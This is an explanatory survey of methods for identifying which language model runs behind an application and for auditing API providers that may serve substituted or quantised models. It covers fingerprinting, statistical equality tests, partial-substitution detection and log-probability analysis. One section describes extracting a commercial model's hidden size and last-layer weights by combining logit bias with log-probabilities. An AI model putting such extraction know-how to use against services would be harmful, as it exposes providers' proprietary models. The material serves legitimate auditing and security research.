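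Style can pass from one model to another through training, as a name can. Sun and colleagues trained untuned versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. A familiar style may therefore reveal whose text a developer trained on rather than which model is running.

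Bhardwaj and Mishra tested a style classifier under conditions closer to those of real applications. They trained it on 14 models' replies to ordinary requests, then tested it on 1,000 simulated applications with system prompts that were not in its training data. It correctly identified the model behind 70.8 percent of the applications from one reply and 79.4 percent from ten. LLMmap's method, which they retrained on the same 14 models, reached about 74 percent.

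The combined method scores each candidate model by taking a weighted average of the probabilities from LLMmap and the style classifier. If LLMmap gives model A 50 percent and model B 40 percent, while the style classifier gives A 20 percent and B 70 percent, equal weights produce 35 percent for A and 55 percent for B. The combined method identified the model behind 86.5 percent of the applications, seven points more than the style classifier alone, which suggests that the two methods often fail on different applications.

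### AdaptPrint: starting from the application's own replies

A long system prompt can change an answer so much that it no longer resembles anything in a database. AdaptPrint, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, deals with this by using the application's own replies as the standard and looking for the candidate model most likely to write them. In a preliminary experiment with four models, Li and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to every reply. Each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own replies.

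AdaptPrint itself needs only text. It starts by having another language model write a question that suits the application's subject. The question should lead to a fairly predictable line of reasoning but leave room for differences in wording. AdaptPrint sends it to the application and then makes three comparisons:

- **Direct:** every candidate model answers the same question, and AdaptPrint compares its answer with the application's.
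- **Continuation:** every candidate receives the beginning of the application's reply and continues it. AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the application actually wrote next. It does this from three different points in the reply and keeps the two best scores.
- **Follow-up:** the application and all the candidates answer a second question, with the first question and the application's reply as context.

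The continuation and follow-up steps help because the application's reply already reflects its hidden instructions. A long extract from a medical chatbot's reply gives a candidate model much of the context it needs, even without the chatbot's system prompt.

Each comparison produces a score that is half similarity of meaning and half similarity of wording. AdaptPrint measures meaning by the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, and wording by the Jaccard index, which is the number of short phrases the texts share divided by the number of different phrases that appear in either. If one reply has 8 phrases, the other has 10 and they share 6, the index is 6 / (8 + 10 − 6), or 0.5. AdaptPrint adds the direct score, the two continuation scores and the follow-up score with equal weights, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

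Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models under 18 system prompts (216 cases), with 27 candidate models to choose from. With three starting questions, it ranked the right model first in 80.6 percent of cases and among the top five in 92.1 percent. With only one, accuracy was between 56 and 66 percent, depending on the question. Running the models cost about four cents per application.

ZeroPrint scored 48.1 percent, the best of the earlier methods in this test but 32.5 points below AdaptPrint. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ZeroPrint, which replaces a few words in a question with similar ones and measures how the model's answer changes. LLMmap scored 36.6 percent.

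AdaptPrint's lead depends a good deal on the other methods' reference data. For the 48.1 percent figure, ZeroPrint's stored fingerprints came from models running under one general system prompt. Li and colleagues also ran a version with only 12 candidates and with stored fingerprints from all the other system prompts in the test. AdaptPrint then led by 8.8 points, with 87 percent to ZeroPrint's 78.2 percent. With only one starting question, the two were about level. AdaptPrint's advantage is therefore greatest for a tester who has no references from applications with similar instructions.

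AdaptPrint did worst on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, the only one of the 12 models it identified in fewer than 10 of 18 cases. MiMo tends to write very long replies, and the extra phrases lower its Jaccard index even when its reply covers everything in the application's reply. A measure that ignored the extra phrases identified MiMo in 13 of 18 cases, but accuracy fell to 32.4 percent when Li and colleagues applied that measure to all the models.

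To detect models missing from the list, AdaptPrint measures the gap between the scores of the two best candidates. In the example with three stored vectors, B led by 0.20 when it was on the list. When it was missing, A led by only 0.07, so a required gap of 0.1 would have rejected the match. The unlisted relative of A would still have passed, with a lead of 0.20. The rule can also reject a correct match if the list contains two similar models, since both will score highly.

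AdaptPrint also assumes one model answers throughout. If a router sends the two questions to different models, the comparisons mix their behaviour. Li and colleagues expect this to be uncommon when the router chooses by subject, because both questions are on the same topic, but they did not test it. Their list also had no Anthropic models and contained mostly smaller, cheaper models, so the results don't show how well the method separates the most capable ones.

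### Why LLMmap scores 95 percent in one test and 37 in another

LLMmap's accuracy has varied widely between studies:

| Test | Models to choose from | Reference data | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, closed-set | 42 | Classifier trained on all the models under many configurations | 95% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, model absent from training | 42 | Stored vectors | 81% |
| Bhardwaj and Mishra | 14 | Classifier trained on all the models, tested with new system prompts | 74–75% |
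| Li and colleagues, varied references | 12 | Stored fingerprints from the other system prompts | 57% |
| Li and colleagues, general references | 27 | Stored fingerprints from one general system prompt | 37% |

These figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. The length of the list explains little of the difference, since a longer list should make the task harder, yet LLMmap did best with the longest one. Preparation matters more. LLMmap scored 95 percent after being trained on every model it might have to identify, under dozens of configurations each. Li and colleagues had it match stored fingerprints instead, so it is fairer to compare their result with the 81 percent that Pasquini and colleagues reported for models absent from training.

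The system prompts explain much of what remains. Li and colleagues took ten of their 18 prompts from collections of instructions for real assistants, such as a coding helper and a shopping guide. Seven of the ten were more than five times as long as any prompt the team borrowed from LLMmap. Fingerprints stored using a general prompt do not reflect such long instructions. Bhardwaj and Mishra also made the test harder than the original. They describe training LLMmap at temperatures up to 0.5 and testing it at higher ones, where answers vary more.

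Guardrails can reduce accuracy further by blocking questions. Li and colleagues checked each method's questions against several guardrails. A filter for off-topic requests flagged 133 of 144 for LLMmap and 112 of 180 for ZeroPrint, but only 3 of 54 for AdaptPrint, which writes its questions to fit the application. Another filter classed four of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to bypass safety rules. They counted these blocks in a separate test, so the blocks do not explain the 37 percent, but a real application with such filters would leave LLMmap with few usable answers. Even without a filter, a model told to discuss only cooking may decline other questions.

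LLMmap's 42 models included a few fine-tuned versions of others on the list, and these accounted for some of its errors. Pasquini and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with five versions that other developers had fine-tuned. The medical version's vector was the furthest from the original's. The closest vector belonged to a version whose developers had removed its safety training, because removing it mainly changed how the model answered harmful requests.

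Shao and colleagues tested related models on a much larger scale with LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models and setups derived from seven base models. It includes fine-tuned and merged models, as well as unchanged models with new system prompts or document retrieval. The task is to determine whether one model derives from another, rather than to name the model, because a model's owner wants to know this when checking for a breach of licence.

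The results are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. LLMmap scored 0.632 and ZeroPrint 0.720. An AUC of 0.632 cannot be compared with an accuracy of 63 percent, and a low AUC on this task does not mean LLMmap is bad at naming models on a list.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) has the best result on LeaFBench among methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor a trained classifier. It starts from the same idea as ZeroPrint but misspells a few words in each question. For every altered question, it measures how each model's answer shifts and subtracts that model's average shift to isolate its reaction to that particular alteration. It then checks whether the two models react in the same way. The AUC was 0.776 when the alterations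 were correctly paired and 0.494, no better than guessing, when they were deliberately mismatched.

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs, SetPrint detected 40 percent of related pairs and LLMmap detected 25 percent. REEF, which reads a model's internal activity, detected 63 percent. Because SetPrint misses about six in ten of the derived models in the benchmark at this threshold, an owner who runs it and finds no match has little reason to rule out copying.

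## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

A hypothesis test can compare an endpoint's answers with reference samples from a trusted copy of the named model. The null hypothesis is that both give every possible answer with the same probability. The alternative is that the probabilities differ for at least some questions.

The tester sends the same questions, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model it names, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Sampling makes even two sets from the same model differ a little, so the tester calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This proportion is the p-value. If it falls below a level chosen in advance, often 5 percent, the tester rejects the null hypothesis that the two models are the same and flags the endpoint.

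The test's false-alarm rate equals the chosen significance level only if the null hypothesis correctly describes how honest providers' endpoints behave. Much of the difficulty is in getting that description right, because honest providers run the same model in different ways.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two answers are. Let y and y′ be two answers from the reference model P, let z and z′ be two answers from the endpoint Q, and let E stand for the average. The squared discrepancy is:

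MMD²(P, Q) = E[ k(y, y′) ] + E[ k(z, z′) ] − 2 E[ k(y, z) ]

The first two terms measure the similarity between answers from the same source, and the third measures the similarity between answers from different sources. If P and Q are the same model, the terms cancel and the result is zero. The test compares only answers to the same question and then averages over the questions.

Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two texts agree. It is related to the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which they differ. If every word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" score 3.

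The calculation is easiest to follow with answers of a single token. Suppose that model P answers a question with A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, while model Q answers A 60 percent and B 40 percent. The kernel gives 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't, so its average is the probability of a match:

- Two answers from P match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.
- Two answers from Q match with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.
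- An answer from P matches one from Q with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08.

With longer answers, this kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it misses correlations between positions. A model that answers AA half the time and BB half the time has a discrepancy of zero from one that answers AB half the time and BA half the time, although the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but found that the kernel still detected the common alterations better than kernels that don't have the gap, at least in small samples. A kernel that counts only identical answers, for instance, gets almost no information when every long answer is different.

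A tester can use a permutation test to judge whether a measured discrepancy is too large to be chance. The tester pools the answers to a question from both sources, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the discrepancy between them. Repeating this many times shows what discrepancies look like when the source makes no difference. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012 and a test at the 5 percent level flags the endpoint. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues had reference answers to spare, so they drew both groups from the reference model instead. The two procedures gave similar results.

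### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they ran themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages, collected an average of ten answers per passage, and compared up to 50 tokens of each. The altered versions included watermarked models and quantised ones. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 32, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes its answers slightly. The median power across the alterations was 77.4 percent, but it varied greatly by model:

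| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Watermarked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The test had a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent, so a detection rate of 6 or 8 percent means it hardly detected the change. A pass is therefore weak evidence against 8-bit quantisation for Gemma 2 9B, but good evidence against it for Llama 3 70B.

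Commercial endpoints often return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which weakens the test. For the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B, power fell from 93 to 38 percent, but it rose to 100 percent with 50 answers per passage instead of ten.

Complete replacement by another model is easier to detect. Even when it compared characters, the test detected every swap between model families in the experiment. Its power ranged from 53 to 100 percent for pairs within the Llama family, and was above 50 percent for a Llama model that had gone through one round of further training on 1,000 examples.

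The test is just as sensitive to changes unrelated to the weights. When Gao and colleagues ran the right model at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test rejected it at least 97 percent of the time. A rejection shows that the answers have a different distribution, but the cause may be a harmless difference in settings.

### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could produce the reference samples themselves. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both, which is known as testing a composite null hypothesis. They also lowered the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, repeated the test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint only if at least half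 the repetitions rejected it. Each audit cost at most 93 cents.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed:

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Replicate | 2 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia passages, the output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's, which could come from different sampling settings or different weights. The audit could not establish the cause of the differences for any provider.

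A flag is also weak evidence about an endpoint's quality. Fireworks's flagged endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B solved 68 percent of a set of programming problems, against 67 percent for the 32-bit reference. Groq's flagged endpoint for the same model solved 26 percent. The 16-bit reference, which the audit counted as honest, solved 39 percent.

Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. At the time, Together was also one of only two providers that had disclosed any optimisation likely to change the answers, in its case quantisation. The results describe services as they were in 2024, and at least one of them, Anyscale's, closed during data collection.

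### Why partial substitution is hard to see

In the one-token example, suppose the provider sends only 10 percent of requests to Q and the rest to P. The endpoint then answers A 78 percent of the time (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60), two percentage points less often than P alone. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.6568, and an answer from the endpoint matches one from P with probability 0.668. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.6568 − 2 × 0.668, or 0.0008.

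When only a tenth of the requests go to Q, the squared discrepancy falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. The same rule holds for any pair of models and any kernel. If a share s of the requests goes to Q, every difference between the endpoint and P is s times the corresponding difference between Q and P, so the squared discrepancy is s² times the one between Q and P.

Smaller switches take more queries to detect. Suppose the tester knows P's true percentages, looks for a shortage of A answers, and wants a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. Detecting a complete switch to Q takes about 30 answers. Detecting a 10 percent switch takes about 2,500, because halving the random error in a percentage requires four times as many answers.

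Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) show in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that the square rule has an exception. If the substitute often gives answers that the named model almost never gives, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to 1/s. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are of this kind. If the substitute handles 10 percent of queries, each query has a 5 percent chance of producing such an answer, and 59 queries give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If it handles 5 percent, the tester needs 119 queries, about twice as many, whereas the square rule would require four times as many. When such answers exist, a tester who counts them can therefore need far fewer queries than one who compares averages.

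Zhang and colleagues detect partial substitution by asking models for short random numbers or strings. Models are poor at producing random output, and each favors different answers. The researchers tested the method on 17 models available through OpenRouter, simulating partial substitution by mixing real answers from two models. With 30 percent substitution and 80 queries, the method detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. It also estimated the share of substituted requests, typically to within four percentage points, if the substitute was in its library of known models. When the substitute was not in the library, the method still detected substitution 78 percent of the time.

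These averages cover only 218 of the 272 possible pairings of a named model and a substitute. The method first checks whether two models differ enough to test, and this check excluded the other 54 pairs. Many of those were closely related models, such as two Qwen models, and a provider looking for a cheap substitute might well choose a model closely related to the one it names.

### Cai and colleagues' comparison of methods

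*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several kinds of check against providers that try to avoid detection. These providers might use a quantised version of the model, randomly answer some requests with a substitute model, treat recognisable test questions differently from ordinary ones, or return less information with each answer.

Style classifiers could not tell models from their quantised versions. Sun and colleagues had trained theirs to tell different models apart. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind to separate four open models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 answers from each version. They tried two 8-bit formats and four types of classifier. Accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 percent in all 32 combinations, where guessing gives 50 percent, so quantisation evidently leaves a model's style almost unchanged.

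Asking the model about itself did not help either. Cai and colleagues asked each model and its 8-bit version identity questions 500 times. The answers included at most the model family and developer, which are the same for both versions. When asked directly about their size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

Scores on standard benchmark tests barely differed between Llama 3 70B and its 8-bit version. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original scored 78.2 percent and the 8-bit version 77.8 percent. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2 percent against 29.6 percent. A provider that does not state its temperature can also blame a low score on that setting. Because benchmark questions are public, a provider could recognise them.

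The MMD test did better, but only under favourable conditions. On smaller models, its power to detect an 8-bit version stayed below 20 percent and was usually near 5 percent, even when that version supplied every answer. This agrees with the 8 percent that Gao and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, but not with their 79 percent for Llama 3 8B. Cai and colleagues therefore studied mixing on two 70B models, where the test worked well when the 8-bit version supplied every answer. When it supplied only 20 percent of them, power fell to about 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate. Power should fall steeply under the square rule, because a 20 percent share leaves only 4 percent of the squared discrepancy. Restoring the original power would then take about 25 times as many answers.

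Setting the temperature to zero and checking whether an endpoint's answers are identical to a reference copy's is not a reliable substitute for a statistical test. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 100 questions, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the reference copies. The researchers attribute this to rounding differences in the hardware and to differences in the providers' software.

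"Are You Getting What You Pay For? Auditing Model Substitution in LLM APIs" concludes that no software method available to users can reliably detect substitution by a determined provider. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal where a service returned them, and the paper describes trusted hardware as the most robust solution, if providers adopt it. Its tests of text-based methods mostly used 8-bit versions of the named model, which are among the hardest substitutes to detect, so the results are much weaker evidence about whether these methods would catch a provider that serves an entirely different model.

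### Ranking each answer among reference answers

The MMD test needs several answers to the same question, and a provider might notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question to the endpoint only once and uses questions from real conversations with ChatGPT. The tester runs the named model locally and has it answer every question 100 times.

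The local model then scores all 101 answers by how predictable their words are. For each token, it sorts its whole vocabulary from most to least likely and finds the token's position. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these positions. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.37. If the endpoint serves the model it names, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over 100 questions about ten ranks should fall between 0 and 0.1, ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from this even spread.

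Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's statistical power over all levels of substitution, from none to complete. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged 39 to 64 percent and the MMD test 21 to 63 percent. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions, for which the rank test averaged 5 percent on two of the models and 13 percent on the third. Both tests easily detected a hidden system prompt that removed a model's restrictions, with averages of 86 to 90 percent for the rank test and 75 to 82 percent for the MMD test.

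Zhu and colleagues also compared the tests on commercial services. The MMD test rejected one provider's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test rejected it only 19 percent of the time. The MMD test rejected it so often because each answer was missing a space at the start. The test's Hamming kernel compares texts position by position, so one missing character shifts all the others. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent. A tester who relied on the MMD test alone would have wrongly concluded that the provider was serving a different model.

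The rank test works only for models whose weights are public, because it needs a local copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knows the method.

### Allowing for honest differences between providers

When Zhang and colleagues compared providers that all offered the same open model, their method distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantisation and differences in the software that runs the model. A test that treats every difference as suspicious will flag many honest providers, unless almost all of these providers were substituting models. *KBF* (2026), which describes a method for auditing companies that resell access to models, notes that false alarms can implicate honest resellers.

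To avoid flagging an endpoint for normal variation, a test can measure how much the named model's answers vary from run to run. *KBF* asks factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they get right. It compares the endpoint's answers with stored answers from the official service and flags the endpoint only if there are more mismatches than the official model's own variation would explain. Suppose the official model's new answers differ from its stored ones on at most 5 percent of questions. In a test of 100 questions, an endpoint serving that model would then produce ten or more mismatches less than 3 percent of the time, so ten would be a reasonable threshold.

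*API-TAIL* (Mei and colleagues, 2026), which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October, addresses the harder case of partial substitution at an endpoint whose settings the tester does not know. Providers choose temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add default system prompts, usually without documenting these settings. The null hypothesis therefore has to cover many configurations. Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19 for each model and type of request.

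The method relies on these settings changing all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that look very odd for the named model.

To find odd answers, the tester runs a local copy of the named model and calculates the surprisal of every token in the endpoint's answer. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. The tester subtracts the surprisal that the model would show on average at that position, adds up the results for the whole answer, and divides by the standard deviation:

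z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the named model would choose A with probability 80 percent and B with probability 20 percent at each token, a typical 20-token answer contains four Bs and has a z of 0. An answer with 14 Bs has a z of about 5.6, which is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Suppose an honest provider uses a higher temperature, so that B appears 30 percent of the time. A typical answer then has six Bs, and its z at the original temperature is 1.1. The z values of the whole batch rise, so more answers will cross any fixed limit. API-TAIL corrects for this by trying 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and choosing the one at which the z values sum to nearly zero, which is about 1.64 in this example. The typical answer's z returns to 0, while the answer with 14 Bs still has a z of 3.9.

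The last step is to count the answers with a z above 3. Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under every configuration and, for each configuration, found the count that 95 percent of the audits did not exceed. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which was between five and eight out of 200 answers, depending on the model and the type of request.

They tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which many companies serve through OpenRouter. Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. To measure power, they mixed real answers from a substitute with answers from the named model that they had generated themselves. They used short answers of at most 30 tokens with fixed settings, and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings. The power with 200 requests, of which 10 percent went to the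 substitute, was as follows:

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
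| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69 percent in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. With 400 requests, power rose from 33 to 62 percent in one of them and from 42 to 71 percent in another. In the third it stayed at zero, and it reached only 7 percent when a quarter of the requests went to the old release. The old release was much easier to detect in long answers from a different provider, so detection depends on how the substitute runs as well as which model it is.

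Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD and rank tests to the same set of honest configurations. Neither test detected 10 percent substitution on short answers, because thresholds high enough to accept every honest configuration were too high to detect such a small share of substituted answers. The comparison comes from the company that developed the competing method, but the result fits the square rule, since both tests look for a shift in the whole distribution.

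The false-alarm rate depends on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues excluded ten others that served 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. Several of the 4-bit Gemma endpoints failed between 13 and 53 percent of audits with long answers. The false-alarm rate also depends on the test's list of configurations. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from that list, the rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5 to 27 percent. The test can therefore protect honest providers only if the tester has included the settings they use.

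### Substitution partway through a conversation

All these tests use separate questions, but a reseller could change models during a conversation. Tian (*Contagious Fingerprints*, 2026) found that a model that continues another model's conversation starts to write like that model. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5 after four turns, a style classifier detected the substitute 72 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same developer as Sonnet, detection fell from 87 to 54 percent.

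The conversation also changes the named model's own answers. Tian compared answers that nine models gave late in a long conversation with reference samples from new conversations. The MMD test wrongly rejected all nine models, in 55 to 100 percent of repetitions. Tian's simplified version of *KBF* had a false-alarm rate of 3 percent in long conversations and detected 97 percent of substitutes.

Tian's own solution, called LINEUP, compares the endpoint's replies with reference answers that share the same conversation history. At each turn under audit, the tester sends the conversation so far to the official model four times, then ranks all five replies by how closely they resemble the named model's writing. An honest endpoint's reply comes last one time in five, so a single turn is weak evidence and the test combines several. It converts the endpoint's rank at each turn to a number u between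 0 and 1, where low values mean a poor resemblance, and adds up −2 ln u over the turns. If u is 0.1 in each of four turns, the sum is 18.4. The test flags this endpoint because an honest one would exceed 15.5 over four turns only 5 percent of the time.

In a trial with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the named models, LINEUP had a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent and detected 81 percent of substitutions after four turns. An audit of Sonnet cost about 45 cents. The test does not require the model's weights, so it works for closed models, but the tester needs access to the official service.

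Random partial substitution weakens this test too. In experiments with open models standing in for the named one, LINEUP detected all complete substitutions after eight turns, but only about 78 percent when the substitute wrote half the replies and 35 percent when it wrote a quarter. The references also have to be collected close in time to the replies under audit. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test wrongly flagged three of 24 conversations that really were with Sonnet.

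## What token probabilities reveal about a model and its changes

The tests in the previous section often need hundreds of answers, because text shows only which token the software drew. A service that returns log-probabilities gives the tester more evidence per request. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time, and an update raises that to 62 percent. A tester who knows the original percentage but sees only text needs about 3,700 answers to detect the change with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. The log-probability of "yes" would rise from −0.51 to −0.48, so one request would be enough if the values had no noise.

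Services that return a token's log-probability usually also return those of the most likely alternatives. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed endpoints on OpenRouter and found that Fireworks and Azure returned five values per token, xAI eight and other providers 20. Model vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, but two papers in 2024 showed that such short lists could reveal facts about a model's internal design.

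### The algebra of the last layer

A language model condenses its input into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a list of v scores, or logits:

ℓ = W h

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

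pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Because d is much smaller than v, the model can never produce most lists of v scores. For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a hidden size of two. If the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a hidden vector (a, b) produces the scores (a, b, a + b). C's score is always the sum of the other two, so all the model's outputs lie on one plane in three-dimensional space.

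A model with a different last layer has a different plane. If the bottom row of W is (2, −1), the scores are (a, b, 2a − b). The output (0.6, 0.8, 1.4) fits the original model, since 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, but not this one, which would have given C a score of 0.4.

A tester can also work out the hidden size from the outputs. In the original model, the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the outputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and every other output is a weighted sum of these two. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 1.4) is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. However many outputs the tester collects, only two are linearly independent, so the hidden size is two. In a real model, the number of independent outputs stops growing at the hidden size, d.

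Services return log-probabilities, which determine the scores only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. In the three-token example, this would make the plane undetectable, since any three probabilities that add up to one have only two free values. With 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, losing one constant makes no practical difference.

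### What researchers inferred about OpenAI's models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently showed that this property exposed commercial models. Both teams used logit bias, a setting that lets developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining it with log-probabilities, they could see far more of the list than a service normally returned.

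Carlini and colleagues first measured the hidden size of six open models and were exactly right, or within one, for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of the official 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct. The sizes were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. They also recovered the last layer of ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20.

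Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the number of independent ones levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the model's true width at 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and faulty outputs can only push the count up. The measurement supports the upper limit better than the exact figure. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models of that width do.

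The method reached only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the rest of the model. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. As one defence, the paper suggests refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, since having both made the method about ten times cheaper. Removing logit bias would have hurt developers who use it to block unwanted words. Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to consider leaving the access in place, because customers could use the same property to check which model they were getting.

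### Output spaces as signatures

Finlayson and colleagues tested how particular the output space is with Pythia-70M, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. An output fitted the space of the snapshot that produced it, but not the space of the snapshot before or after. Comparing both the outputs and the space over time can therefore suggest what a provider changed:

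| Outputs | Space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in only a few directions | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The row for LoRA updates remained a proposal for lack of an efficient way to recognise them. Distinguishing a new prompt from a new last layer is useful because text-based tests react to both. But it requires nearly complete lists of token probabilities, which the new restrictions made harder to get.

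This kind of signature is also easy to forge, because anyone who works out a model's space can invent outputs that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter constraint. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which fixes its length. If that length is 1 in the three-token example, then a² + b² = 1 and the possible hidden vectors form a circle. The matrix W stretches the circle into an ellipse on the plane. The output (0.6, 0.8, 1.4) lies on the ellipse, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The output (2, 3, 5) lies on the plane but not on the ellipse, so a check would expose it as a forgery.

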